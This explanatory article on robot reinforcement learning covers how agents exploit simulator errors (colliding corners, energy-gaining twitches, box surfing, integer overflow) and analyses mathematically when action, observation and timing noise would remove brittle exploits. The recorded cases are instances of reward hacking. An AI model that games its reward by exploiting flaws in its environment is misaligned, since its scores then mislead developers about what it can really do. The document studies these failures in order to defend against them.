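# Action noise, observation noise and control jitter as defences against brittle physics exploits

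## What a brittle physics exploit is, and where noise can be added

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers train many robots this way, mostly in a physics simulator, where thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once without damaging any hardware. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the agent's actions based on its observations. The policy is usually a neural network.

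Simulators contain errors, and agents often learn to score well by relying on them, which is called a physics exploit. Some exploits work only if the agent acts with great precision or at exactly the right instant. One remedy is to make such precision impossible during training by adding random noise to the agent's commands, sensor readings or timing.

### How a simulator moves time forward

A simulator does not follow motion continuously. It advances in small fixed steps, often of 5 or 10 thousandths of a second. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a simulator common in robotics research, sets out the standard procedure. The program works out every joint's acceleration from the forces on it, then updates velocity, then position:

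new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

Here h is the length of the step. The procedure treats the acceleration as constant throughout the step, which it rarely is. Shorter steps reduce the error but slow the simulation. Contact is handled as a correction. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes a loop, for another simulator, in which the program abruptly changes the velocities to satisfy the contacts before moving the bodies.

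Several kinds of error can arise within one step. With h at 5 milliseconds, a ball travelling at 10 metres per second moves in jumps of 5 centimetres, so it can pass through a thin board without colliding unless the simulator takes special care to prevent this. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a simplified, faster treatment of gyroscopic forces can make a fast-spinning, lopsided body gain energy until the simulation becomes unstable (newer versions correct for this). Contact probably causes the worst errors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, describes how common shortcuts, such as treating a contact as a single point, can produce spurious forces and unstable grasps.

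### Why optimisation finds the errors

Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected score,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes early rewards count slightly more. Nothing in J refers to the real world. A metre gained by good walking and a metre gained from a spurious contact force are worth the same, and if the spurious force is the easier way to gain metres, the policy that relies on it has the higher J. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases".

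Agents train through so much trial and error that they easily hit rare faults. In *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026) train robot hands with 4,096 simulated copies and gather 98,304 steps of experience before each round of learning. A fault that occurs once in a million steps would turn up about every ten rounds. To exploit it, the agent has to make it happen again, which for some faults takes very precise control.

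### An invented example

Suppose a simulated arm earns points for moving a block along a table. An ordinary push earns 10 points and works if the wrist angle is within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the ideal. But the contact calculation has a fault. If the fingertip lands on the block's edge with the wrist within 0.002 radians (about a tenth of a degree) of one particular angle, the simulator resolves the overlap between finger and block with an enormous force, and the block shoots across the table for 50 points. If the fingertip lands on the edge at any other wrist angle, it slips off and the arm earns nothing.

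The shot is a brittle exploit, meaning a physics exploit that fails when actions, observations or timing change slightly. Its tolerance window, the range of error within which it still works, is 0.002 radians either way. Some exploits are not brittle. If the programmer had set the table's friction far too low, for example, an imprecise shove would send the block just as far, and the tolerance window would be as wide as that of a legitimate push.

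### Once round the control loop

*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source framework for training robots, gives the order of events in one turn of the loop. The policy issues a command, and the simulator applies it over several physics steps. The framework then checks whether the trial, or episode, should end, computes the reward, and prepares the readings the policy will use to choose its next command. In *TaskNPoint* (2026), which teaches a humanoid robot tennis strokes, the physics runs at 200 steps a second and the policy acts on every fourth step, or 50 times a second.

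Noise can enter this loop at the command, at the reading, or through the clock that connects them.

**The command.** Action noise changes the command after the policy has chosen it and before the simulator carries it out:

executed action = chosen action + per-episode offset + per-step noise

The offset is drawn at random once and held for the whole episode, while the per-step noise is redrawn at every control step.

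**The reading.** Observation noise has the same form:

reading = true value + per-episode offset + per-step noise

The reward normally comes from the simulator's exact state, so a wrong reading doesn't reduce the agent's reward unless the agent acts on it. A policy that performs a memorised sequence of commands and hardly uses its sensors could therefore keep exploiting a fault under any amount of observation noise, but action noise would change the commands themselves.

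**The clock.** Control jitter changes when a command takes effect or how long it lasts:

time of effect = time of choice + per-episode delay + per-step jitter

Readings can also arrive late, which causes an error proportional to how fast the measured quantity is changing. If a joint turns at 2 radians a second, a 10-millisecond delay puts the reading off by 0.02 radians.

### Drawn once or drawn every step

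Training software routinely uses both noise drawn at every step and offsets drawn once per episode. *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg*, from the robot-training framework Isaac Lab, includes a noise model that redraws its offset at each reset. The choice between the two has large effects. If a command is always off by the same amount, a policy with memory can notice where the joint actually went, work out the offset in the first few steps and subtract it from then on. It can't do this with per-step noise on the command, because each draw is independent of the last.

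With readings, however, a constant offset can do more harm than per-step noise, because averaging n independent errors shrinks their typical size by a factor of √n but leaves an offset unchanged. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to fit two objects together, with per-step noise of 1 centimetre (one standard deviation) on the objects' positions. On a task of capping a marker pen, the policy scored 964 when the per-step noise was raised to 3 centimetres, but 671 when a constant 3-centimetre offset was added to the usual noise. A policy that could not see the objects scored 338. On a syringe task, large offsets pushed the sighted policy's score below the blind one's. Training with per-step noise had evidently not prepared the hand for a constant error of the same size.

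### Typical settings in 2026

Robotics papers usually list noise under domain randomisation, training across many simulator variants that differ in properties such as mass and friction. The amount of noise is fairly consistent across papers for joint positions but varies much more for everything else.

*CrossBFM* (2026) and *DexWeave* (2026), both on humanoid robots, add noise of up to 0.01 radians (about half a degree) in either direction to joint position readings. Feng and colleagues use 0.02, and *Mind Your Steps* (2026) uses 0.03. The noise on joint velocity readings varies more between papers, from up to 0.1 radians per second in *CrossBFM* to up to 0.5 in *DexWeave*. Constant offsets on joint position are about as large as the noise. *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) gives each joint in each simulated copy of the robot a fixed offset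 of up to 0.010 or 0.015 radians.

The size of the noise added to object positions depends on the sensor. Feng and colleagues, who track objects with a motion-capture system, add only 2 millimetres. *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) imitates the errors of a camera-based estimate by adding 8 millimetres of position noise at each frame, plus an offset of up to 5 centimetres that lasts the whole episode.

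Timing noise is usually a delay that stays constant within an episode, so a policy can get used to it. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) draws a command delay of 0 to 10 milliseconds at each reset. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) uses delays of up to 20 milliseconds, one full control cycle, and Chen and colleagues use up to three control steps, or a tenth of a second at their 30 commands a second. Pei and colleagues are unusual in redrawing the delay, between 0 and 3 steps, every time the policy acts. *Chronos Policy* (2026) goes further and varies the sensor rate, the delivery delay and when each batch of commands begins, though its policy learns from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards.

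Noise on the command itself is the least common addition. Pei and colleagues add per-step noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to commands that run from −1 to 1. A full command moves a joint's target by 0.1 radians, so the noise presumably comes to only 0.002 radians. *ViLoMan* (2026) instead adds a bias of up to 0.1 radians to the target positions of a humanoid's lower-body joints. *CrossBFM* and the paper by Feng and colleagues list delays and noise on the readings, but no per-step noise on the command.

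These settings are meant to match hardware. Feng and colleagues replayed commands on a real hand, found that it responded one or two control steps late, and added a lag of up to two steps to the simulated readings. Chen and colleagues give a purpose for each entry in their table, such as accounting for control latency or sensor mismatch, but none of the entries is there to stop exploits. It is therefore largely a matter of luck whether the noise in a given recipe is wider than a given exploit's tolerance window.

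### Noise that the agent cannot turn off

Agents also add their own randomness, called exploration noise. An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never find a better one, so learning algorithms make it vary its actions. Exploration noise can look just like action noise on a graph of the robot's movements, but it is controlled by the agent rather than the simulator.

One exploration method in Ray, a software library for training agents, adds random noise to the action, scales the noise down as training goes on, and returns the exact action once the user switches exploration off. Feng and colleagues use the PPO algorithm, in which the policy has an average command and a spread around it, and draws each command from that range. The spread starts at 0.5, and training can change it like any other part of the policy. If the arm with the faulty block were trained this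 way, the wide spread would at first make the 50-point shot a rare accident. But each accident raises the score, and training can raise it further by aiming the average at the magic angle and shrinking the spread until the wrist stays inside the window. Feng and colleagues give the agent a small bonus for randomness, which resists the shrinking, while Pei and colleagues set theirs to zero. Exploration noise may therefore delay a brittle exploit, but training can remove the noise when precision raises the score.

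Environment noise is added later in the loop. In the training procedure of Chen and colleagues, the policy first draws its action, including any exploration noise, and the environment then clips the action and delays it by up to three steps. The policy cannot shorten that delay or remove a random error added to its command. It can only move towards behaviour for which the error matters less. The marker and syringe tests suggest that a policy can do more about noise in its readings, which it can average, and more still about offsets that it can work out.

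### The hypothesis, and three results to keep apart

The hypothesis is that noise lowers the expected score of behaviour that needs precision more than that of ordinary behaviour. For the noise to change what the agent learns, the difference must be big enough that ordinary behaviour then has the higher expected score.

The invented arm shows how much noise that takes. If the per-step noise on the wrist angle is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, the shot lands within its window about 8% of the time and earns 4 points on average. The ordinary push almost never fails and still earns 10, so the agent does better without the exploit. With a standard deviation of 0.005 radians, though, the shot lands 31% of the time and earns 15.5 points on average, so the agent should keep taking it even though it usually misses. The two actions earn about the same when the standard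 deviation is near 0.008 radians, four times the half-width of the window. A fault that earned more points per success would need more noise.

The hypothesis can fail in some obvious ways. If a miss has no penalty and the arm can try twenty times in an episode, an 8% chance of success per try is enough for it to hit at least once in about four out of five episodes. An exploit with a wide window, like the slippery table, loses no more to noise than honest behaviour does. Honest behaviour sometimes needs precision too, such as fitting a plunger into a syringe, and noise makes precise actions harder whether or not the simulated physics is right.

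If the noise changes what the agent learns, the exploit may be gone, meaning that the agent no longer uses the fault in the simulator where it trained, even with the noise switched off. The policy may also have become robust, meaning that it keeps its score when disturbed, or it may transfer, meaning that it works on a real robot or in a different simulator. None of these outcomes guarantees the others. For example, a policy that shoves blocks across a frictionless simulated table may be extremely robust but useless on a real table.

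As a comparison for their own method, Feng and colleagues trained policies with the same learning set-up, including noise, but on motions prepared in a different way. On one robot hand, these policies turned a screwdriver in 99.7% of simulated trials but only 2 of 10 real ones. The researchers suspect that the policies were exploiting simulation artefacts, but they did not test this, and a mismatch in friction or motor response alone could produce the same results.

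Even a direct comparison between simulator and robot needs care. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality, so a policy that fails equally badly in both has a gap of zero. They also point out that two policies with the same success rate can differ considerably in robustness.

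## Recorded exploits, and which of them depended on precision

Most of what people know about physics exploits comes from researchers' stories about their own experiments. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from people who use evolutionary search, which makes many random variants of a design, keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies those again. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely.

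The stories are not evidence of how common any kind of exploit is. Lehman and colleagues asked for contributions on mailing lists, received 90 and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which favoured the strangest stories. Nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, or in which an exploit went unnoticed. The contributors describe precision loosely and don't say how much error each exploit could tolerate. But most of the stories explain how the exploit worked, which is enough for a reasonable guess at how noise would affect it.

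The recorded exploits fall into three groups. Brittle exploits need a narrow sequence of actions, so noise should make them less reliable. Speed exploits need fast motion but no particular motion, so noise may leave them intact or even help them. Rule exploits use something the simulator permits however imprecisely the agent acts, so noise should not affect them. None of the researchers who reported these exploits compared them with and without added noise, so the effects of noise described here are inferred.

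### Brittle exploits

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network setting the torque at each creature's joints. When he scored them on jumping, some learned to strike two corners of their own bodies together. Lehman and colleagues report that if the corners met in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air.

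A corner is a small target, and a fast blow leaves little time to correct the aim. Noise on the joint torques would move the point of contact, and many blows would presumably land somewhere harmless. As with the invented arm, though, repeated tries could make up for the misses if the score is the highest point reached in a trial. In evolutionary search, a creature that gets only one trial may also survive by luck.

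OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced two more exploits that depended on an angle. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in MuJoCo. At each step of the main game, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. The agents could push themselves around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock objects in place. An episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

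The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. Some hiders then removed the ramps by pushing them through the outer wall. According to Dharna and colleagues, this worked if the hider pushed the ramp into a corner of the play area "at just the right angle". Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists a similar trick in which seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

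Noise should make both tricks less reliable, though the effect may be smaller than for Sims's jumpers. Pushing a ramp across the floor takes many steps, so the agent can see and correct the ramp's position and orientation along the way, and independent errors in the pushing force partly cancel out. If the first push fails, the hider can try again in the remaining preparation time.

A brittle exploit can also depend on the order of moves. Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that played the Atari game Q\*bert and found a specific sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, which raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. This is a fault in the game's rules more than in its physics. Joystick moves are discrete, so noise would have to replace or delay whole moves to break the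 sequence.

Legitimate behaviour can be just as delicate. In another of the stories, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a small box around. The search found a way of hitting the box that forced the fingers open and left the box held firmly between them. The physics may be valid, but noise could disrupt this behaviour too.

### Speed exploits

Sims also evolved swimmers, some of which moved at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simple Euler method that Sims first used to calculate motion. The method worked well for ordinary movement, but its errors built up when a part moved fast, and the creatures gained energy from these errors.

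A weight on a frictionless spring shows why speed matters. Its energy should stay the same for ever. The simplest version of Euler's method calculates both the new position and the new velocity from the old values, and at every step it multiplies the energy of the spring and weight by

1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the number of swings per second and h is the length of the step. (The standard procedure described earlier uses the new velocity to update the position, which avoids this steady growth.) With a step of 10 milliseconds, a weight that swings once a second gains about 48% in energy per swing. One that swings five times a second ends each swing with more than six times the energy it started with. The growth doesn't depend on when the swing begins or how wide it is.

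A swimmer is more complicated than a spring, but if the same kind of error was at work, almost any fast twitch would have gained energy from it. Per-step noise on the joint torques is a series of fast twitches, so it could have given the swimmers more free energy, although random twitching might not have pushed them in a useful direction.

Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues report that the search produced robots with only a few cells, which therefore had long time steps. Their bottom cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

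Before the simulator reacts, a cell can reach a depth of roughly its speed times the length of the time step. If the corrective force is proportional to depth, as with a spring, doubling the time step doubles the maximum depth and quadruples the energy released. The robot doesn't need good timing, since any landing that is fast enough gives it a push. Noise in its movements would not shorten the time step, which depended on the body, and extra shaking might even produce more landings.

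The most recent case is a robotic fish. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, built a soft fish with a single motor that bends its tail, and trained its policies in a simple simulator. The simulated water has no memory, so the force on the tail depends only on how fast the tail is moving at that instant. If the tail swings f times a second with amplitude A, then

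tail speed v = 2πfA

thrust ∝ v²

In this model, a 30-degree swing once a second produces the same thrust as a 3-degree swing ten times a second. The model leaves out the swirls of water that the tail sheds, which give a real fish much of its thrust.

When the policy could command the motor angle directly, training settled on a small, fast flutter. In simulation, the motor did not reproduce the rapid oscillation the policy commanded, and even the motion that reached the tail was mostly outside the range of 1 to 4 swings a second in which Maloney and colleagues had measured the water forces. In those measuring runs, 92% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4 swings a second, compared with 44% for the unconstrained policy. They expected the flutter to fail on the real fish but never tried it there, so the failure to transfer is only suspected, although the policy had clearly left the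 region where its simulator is trustworthy.

Noise would probably not have cured it. Suppose a random error n, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, is added to the tail's velocity. The average squared speed becomes

E[(v + n)²] = v² + σ²

so in this model shaking the tail increases the average thrust. The motor would smooth out part of any noise in the command, which would weaken the effect but not reverse it. A fixed delay would simply make the same flutter start later. The simulated runs also varied the fish's mass, the stiffness of its tail and the water forces from one episode to the next, and the policy fluttered anyway, so it was not relying on one exact setting of the simulator.

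In one of the older stories, robots in the video game *NERO* evolved a "special kind of wiggle" that carried them up vertical walls, thanks to a bug in the game engine. They evolved it consistently, which suggests that it was easy to find and perhaps didn't need much precision. But Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the wiggle had to be exact or just fast, so it is hard to tell whether the exploit depended on precision.

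### Rule exploits

The best-known hide-and-seek exploit is box surfing. The hiders had already learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' fort. Baker and colleagues explain that agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent standing on a box and holding it could therefore move itself and the box together.

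Surfing takes a long sequence of actions, but none of them seems to need precision. The agents surfed with coarse controls, choosing their pushes from a fixed set of forces and turning grabbing on or off. Noise on the force would make the ride less steady, but the agent could still push itself along without touching the ground.

Baker and colleagues did vary another kind of randomness, the layout of the arena. They counted six stages of strategy, of which surfing was the fifth. All six appeared when the number of agents, the boxes, the starting positions and the walls all varied between episodes. With less variation, fewer stages sometimes appeared, and in the most fixed version the agents reached only two. Randomising the layout didn't prevent surfing and may have helped the agents discover it. However, every version with fewer than six stages also had no interior walls, which could account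 for the difference.

Another hide-and-seek exploit needed even less skill. The first versions of the arena had no outer edge, so hiders could pick up something to hide behind and use their head start to run away forever, even if they ran unsteadily.

Some rule exploits depend on a number becoming too large for the computer to store. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalised high forces on the aircraft and pilot. The search quickly found designs with nearly perfect scores, but they braked so violently that the force exceeded the storage limit. The stored value rolled over, sometimes to zero, and the simulator then scored the landing as perfectly gentle. A force that far above the limit would presumably stay above it if noise changed the braking by a few per cent.

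### How people fixed them

Most of the recorded fixes were patches to the simulator.

| Exploit | Recorded response | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's jumpers and swimmers | Sims patched the faults in collision handling and motion | Simulator |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | More damping at ground contact, a larger minimum body and a new rule for the time step | Simulator and permitted bodies |
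| Wall-climbing in *NERO* | The game's developers closed the loophole | Simulator |
| Hiders running away | Walls around the arena and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside | Simulator and score |
| Box surfing | The hiders learned to lock every box before building their fort | Opponents' behaviour |
| The fluttering fish | A gait generator with a limit on tail frequency | Actions open to the policy |

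None of the researchers responded by adding noise. This is little evidence about whether noise would have worked, since researchers who find a bug usually just fix it. A patch that removes the fault is also better than noise, because it eliminates the exploit at any level of precision.

Somebody has to notice an exploit before it can be patched, and there may be another one behind it. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. OpenAI wrote of the hide-and-seek work that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. Agents can also exploit a simulator that is itself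 a neural network, which is harder to patch because there may be no particular line of code to correct.

The main attraction of noise as a remedy is that it requires no knowledge of the fault, so it might stop brittle exploits that nobody has noticed. Judging by these stories, engineers would still have to find the speed exploits and rule exploits by other means.

### A fault that needs no exploiting policy

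Simulator faults can also change a score when the policy is not at fault. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited five benchmarks for comparing robot policies. Its tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags any object that suddenly moves faster than the robot or gravity could have made it move. It can then replay the episode exactly or with one setting changed.

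In one episode a robot arm placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to a threshold in PhysX, the physics engine behind that benchmark. When PhysX calculates the distance between two objects, it ignores triangles smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, treating their area as negligible. Small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below that threshold. PhysX then reported a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket, when the pieces in question were typically 15 millimetres apart. It removed the whole false overlap in one 4-millisecond step, which means a speed of about 5.4 metres a second.

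The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. The script is given the objects' exact positions and is not trained, so it cannot have learned to exploit anything. On the can task it failed in 22 scenes, and 16 of those failures included an ejection. When the researchers replayed the recorded actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart, 13 of the 22 passed.

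On five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, a model called LingBot-VA succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes with the original engine and in 98 after a smaller threshold repaired the fault. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks. Some of the errors helped the policy, because ejected cans sometimes fell back into the basket. Another model, HyVLA, ranked first of five with the original engine, while with the repaired engine all five ranked in the same order as in tests on a real robot.

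Some faults matter less. In one MuJoCo benchmark, 650 of 2,000 stored starting positions had objects partly inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushed the objects out before the policy acted, and the tested policy did about as well from those positions as from the others.

The audit also comes close to measuring a tolerance window, which the older stories don't. Zhou and colleagues put the can at 300 resting positions near the one that had caused the first ejection, with no robot in the scene, and PhysX ejected it from 91% of them. The fault comes from a small detail of the geometry, but triggering it near that position takes hardly any precision. If the robot misplaced the can slightly, the can would often land in another bad position. Small errors could also move a can from a safe position to a bad one, so an engineer who added noise in this engine and saw the score change would have to check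 whether the policy had changed or only the number of ejected cans.

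## The mathematics of action noise: why narrow peaks in the score disappear

Researchers who reported exploits rarely measured how much error each one could tolerate. But when an exploit's tolerance is known, fairly simple probability gives the amount of noise that would remove its advantage.

### The blurred score

Suppose an agent always starts from the same position and sends n commands, u = (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ). Let J(u) be the score those commands earn in the simulator without noise. Action noise adds a random error e = (e₁, …, eₙ), so the simulator carries out u + e. Training then maximises the average

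J̄(u) = E[ J(u + e) ] = ∫ J(u + z) p(z) dz

where p(z) is the probability density of the error z. Each sequence of commands now earns the average score of the sequences around it, and the likeliest errors count most. Photo editors blur pictures with the same calculation, using brightness instead of score, and mathematicians call it a convolution. A tall, thin spike in J sinks into a low mound because nearly all of its neighbours score badly, while a broad hill hardly changes.

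For small errors, a Taylor expansion approximates J near u by its slope and curvature:

J(u + e) ≈ J(u) + Σᵢ eᵢ ∂J/∂uᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢeⱼ ∂²J/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ

If the errors average zero, the slope terms cancel out. If they are also independent with variance σ², the average of eᵢeⱼ is zero unless i = j, which leaves

J̄(u) ≈ J(u) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ ∂²J/∂uᵢ²

The second derivatives are negative at the top of a peak, and the sharper the peak, the more negative they are. Noise therefore lowers the score more at a sharp peak than at a broad one. Noise raises the score where it curves upwards. For example, the simulated fish's thrust was proportional to v², whose second derivative is 2, so the formula adds the same σ² that made shaking the tail worthwhile.

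This approximation is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the width of the peak, and noise that small rarely eliminates an exploit. A bell-shaped peak of height H and width s that depends on a single command has an exact blurred height of H × s/√(s² + σ²). With s = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, the peak keeps 37% of its height, whereas the approximation gives an impossible negative score. The approximation also fails for an exploit that gives the same score anywhere inside its window and nothing outside. The second derivative inside the window is zero, so the formula predicts no loss.

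Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, proved a relation that holds for normally distributed noise of any size. For a single command it is

∂J̄/∂(σ²) = ½ ∂²J̄/∂u²

The curvature on the right is that of the blurred score, so a peak sinks quickly at first and more slowly as it flattens.

Noise also limits how steep the blurred score can be. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, proved that if a score never exceeds M in size, normally distributed noise keeps the slope of its blurred version to at most M/σ, however jagged the original is. With M = 100 and σ = 0.05, moving the aim by 0.01 changes the expected score by at most 20 points. Because the result requires a bounded score, it gives no protection against a fault that supplies unlimited energy.

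### An older result about noisy inputs

Researchers had studied noise as a penalty on sharpness in ordinary neural networks, which learn from examples instead of rewards. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, pointed out that a network trained on jittered inputs effectively learns a blurred version of its target. They also noted that training with jitter needs many more samples to average over the noise.

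Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the penalty. Suppose a network turns an input x into an output y(x), and training minimises half the squared difference between y and a target t. Expanding the error as above produces two extra terms, one containing the squared slope of y and the other containing (y − t) times its second derivative. Near the best fit, the differences y − t average out at each input, so the second-derivative term disappears and

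error with noise ≈ error without noise + (η²/2) × average of Σ (∂y/∂x)²

where η² is the variance of the noise. Training with noise therefore penalises networks whose output changes quickly with the input. Bishop assumes small noise that averages zero and is uncorrelated between inputs, a large set of examples, and a network flexible enough to fit the average target well. He obtains a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification.

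He adds noise to the inputs, so the nearest equivalent in control is observation noise. The result doesn't carry over directly to action noise because a policy has no target outputs to average out the second-derivative term. Action noise penalises the curvature of the score.

### An exploit that needs ten exact actions

Suppose an exploit earns 100 points if each of ten consecutive actions lands within w of its target, and nothing otherwise. The simulator adds noise to every action, drawn afresh each time from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Honest play earns 10 points, and the noise has little effect on it.

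The best the agent can do is aim each action at the middle of its window. The chance that one action lands is then

p = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since the errors are independent, all ten actions land with probability p¹⁰.

With σ = 0.05 and w = 0.02, p is about 0.31, and the chance that all ten actions succeed, p¹⁰, is about 8 in a million. The exploit earns less than a thousandth of a point on average, so honest play scores far more. With the same noise and w = 0.1, p is about 0.954 and all ten actions succeed 63% of the time. The exploit then earns 63 points on average, so the agent should keep using it.

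The two strategies break even when

100 × p¹⁰ = 10

This gives p = 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.794, which requires w/σ ≈ 1.27, or σ ≈ 0.79w. A standard deviation of 0.016 is enough for the narrow window of 0.02, while the wide window needs 0.079.

The same calculation gives the break-even noise for other exploits, still against honest play worth 10:

| Exact actions needed | Exploit worth 100 | Exploit worth 1,000 |
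|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0w | 80w |
| 10 | 0.79w | 1.1w |
| 100 | 0.44w | 0.50w |

The size of the prize strongly affects the break-even noise when only one action has to be exact, but has little effect when many do, because the chance of success then falls so steeply as noise increases. For ten actions, a prize ten times larger raises the break-even noise by only about 40%. Noise should therefore work best against exploits that need long, precise sequences of actions.

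The shape of the noise distribution matters too. If the error is uniform between −b and b, the exploit loses nothing until b exceeds w, and the break-even point for ten actions is b ≈ 1.26w.

By these numbers, typical action noise also seems to provide little protection. The per-step command noise that Pei and colleagues used for their robot hand was presumably about 0.002 radians. If honest play scored a tenth as much as a ten-action exploit, noise of that size would defeat the exploit only if the window for each action were narrower than about 0.0025 radians either way.

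### Free retries

The calculation so far allows one attempt per episode. If a miss costs nothing and the agent has time for m attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − p¹⁰)^m

Suppose σ and w are both 0.02, so the noise is somewhat above the break-even level. A single attempt at the exploit succeeds 2.2% of the time and is worth 2.2 points on average, well below honest play. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 10.5%, which makes the exploit slightly better than honest play again.

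At σ = 0.05, the agent would need about 12,500 attempts for a 10% chance of success. At 50 actions a second, those attempts would take around 40 minutes, far longer than the episodes in most robot training. Enough noise can therefore stop retries from working too, if each retry must start from the first action.

Some faults might let the agent keep its progress. If a miss leaves everything where it was, the agent can repeat the failed action. With p = 0.31, each of the ten actions then takes about 3.2 tries on average, so the noise that made the exploit almost impossible only lengthens it from ten actions to about 32.

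### What feedback can correct

The formula for the blurred score treats the commands as fixed in advance, but most policies use sensors and can respond to what the noise has done. Suppose an exploit requires an object to be within 0.1 of a certain spot after ten moves, and each move follows

new position = old position + command + error

An agent that sends memorised commands accumulates all ten errors. With σ = 0.05, the final position has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16, and the object ends up inside the window 47% of the time. An agent that sees the position can aim each move at the spot from the object's current position, so only the last error remains and the success rate rises to 95%.

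Feedback can't remove that last error, because the noise acts after the policy has chosen its command. Action noise therefore defends much better against exploits that need an exact action at a particular moment than against those that need an object to reach a particular place eventually.

*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) notes that noise doesn't change the best policy when the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. The expansion of the blurred score shows why. A quadratic score has the same curvature everywhere, so noise lowers every plan's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Noise can change what the agent does only if it lowers some plans' scores more than others.

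Kappen illustrates this with a drunken spider that wants to get home. The shortest route is a narrow bridge over a lake, but the spider can also walk around it. In the numerical version, the bridge extends 0.1 to either side of its centre line and takes 4 units of time to cross. With a noise variance of 0.001 per unit of time, a spider that didn't steer would drift by about 0.06 during the crossing, and the best route from most positions near the lake is over the bridge. With a variance of 0.1, it would drift by about 0.6 and almost certainly fall in, so the best route is around the lake. The noise also makes it worth keeping some distance from the shore.

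The mathematics behind the example adds up the possible paths. If S is the total cost of one path, then the lowest expected cost from a given position is

−λ log( sum over paths of exp(−S/λ) )

where λ is proportional to the noise variance. When λ is small, the cheapest path dominates the sum. As λ grows, a route surrounded by many acceptable paths can beat a cheaper route with few. An exploit with a narrow tolerance window is like the bridge, in that hardly any of the neighbouring paths also work.

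Kappen allows almost any dynamics and any obstacles, but he restricts the controls. The command has to enter the equations of motion linearly, the penalty on effort has to be quadratic, and the noise has to act in the same directions as the command and be strongest where control is penalised least. Action noise always acts in the same directions as the command, because it enters through the command. A training recipe may not meet the other conditions, so the spider example is better as an explanation of the mechanism than as a prediction for a particular robot.

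In another of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two tiny gaps. With noise, the best plan is to steer towards the midpoint between the gaps and choose one only when the particle is close. A policy could treat an exploit the same way, playing honestly until it happens to be in a good position to use the fault. If honest play is still available after a failed attempt, any chance of success raises the expected score. But the gain can be too small to learn from. In the ten-action example with σ = 0.05, it would be less than a thousandth of a point.

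### Averaging and correlated noise

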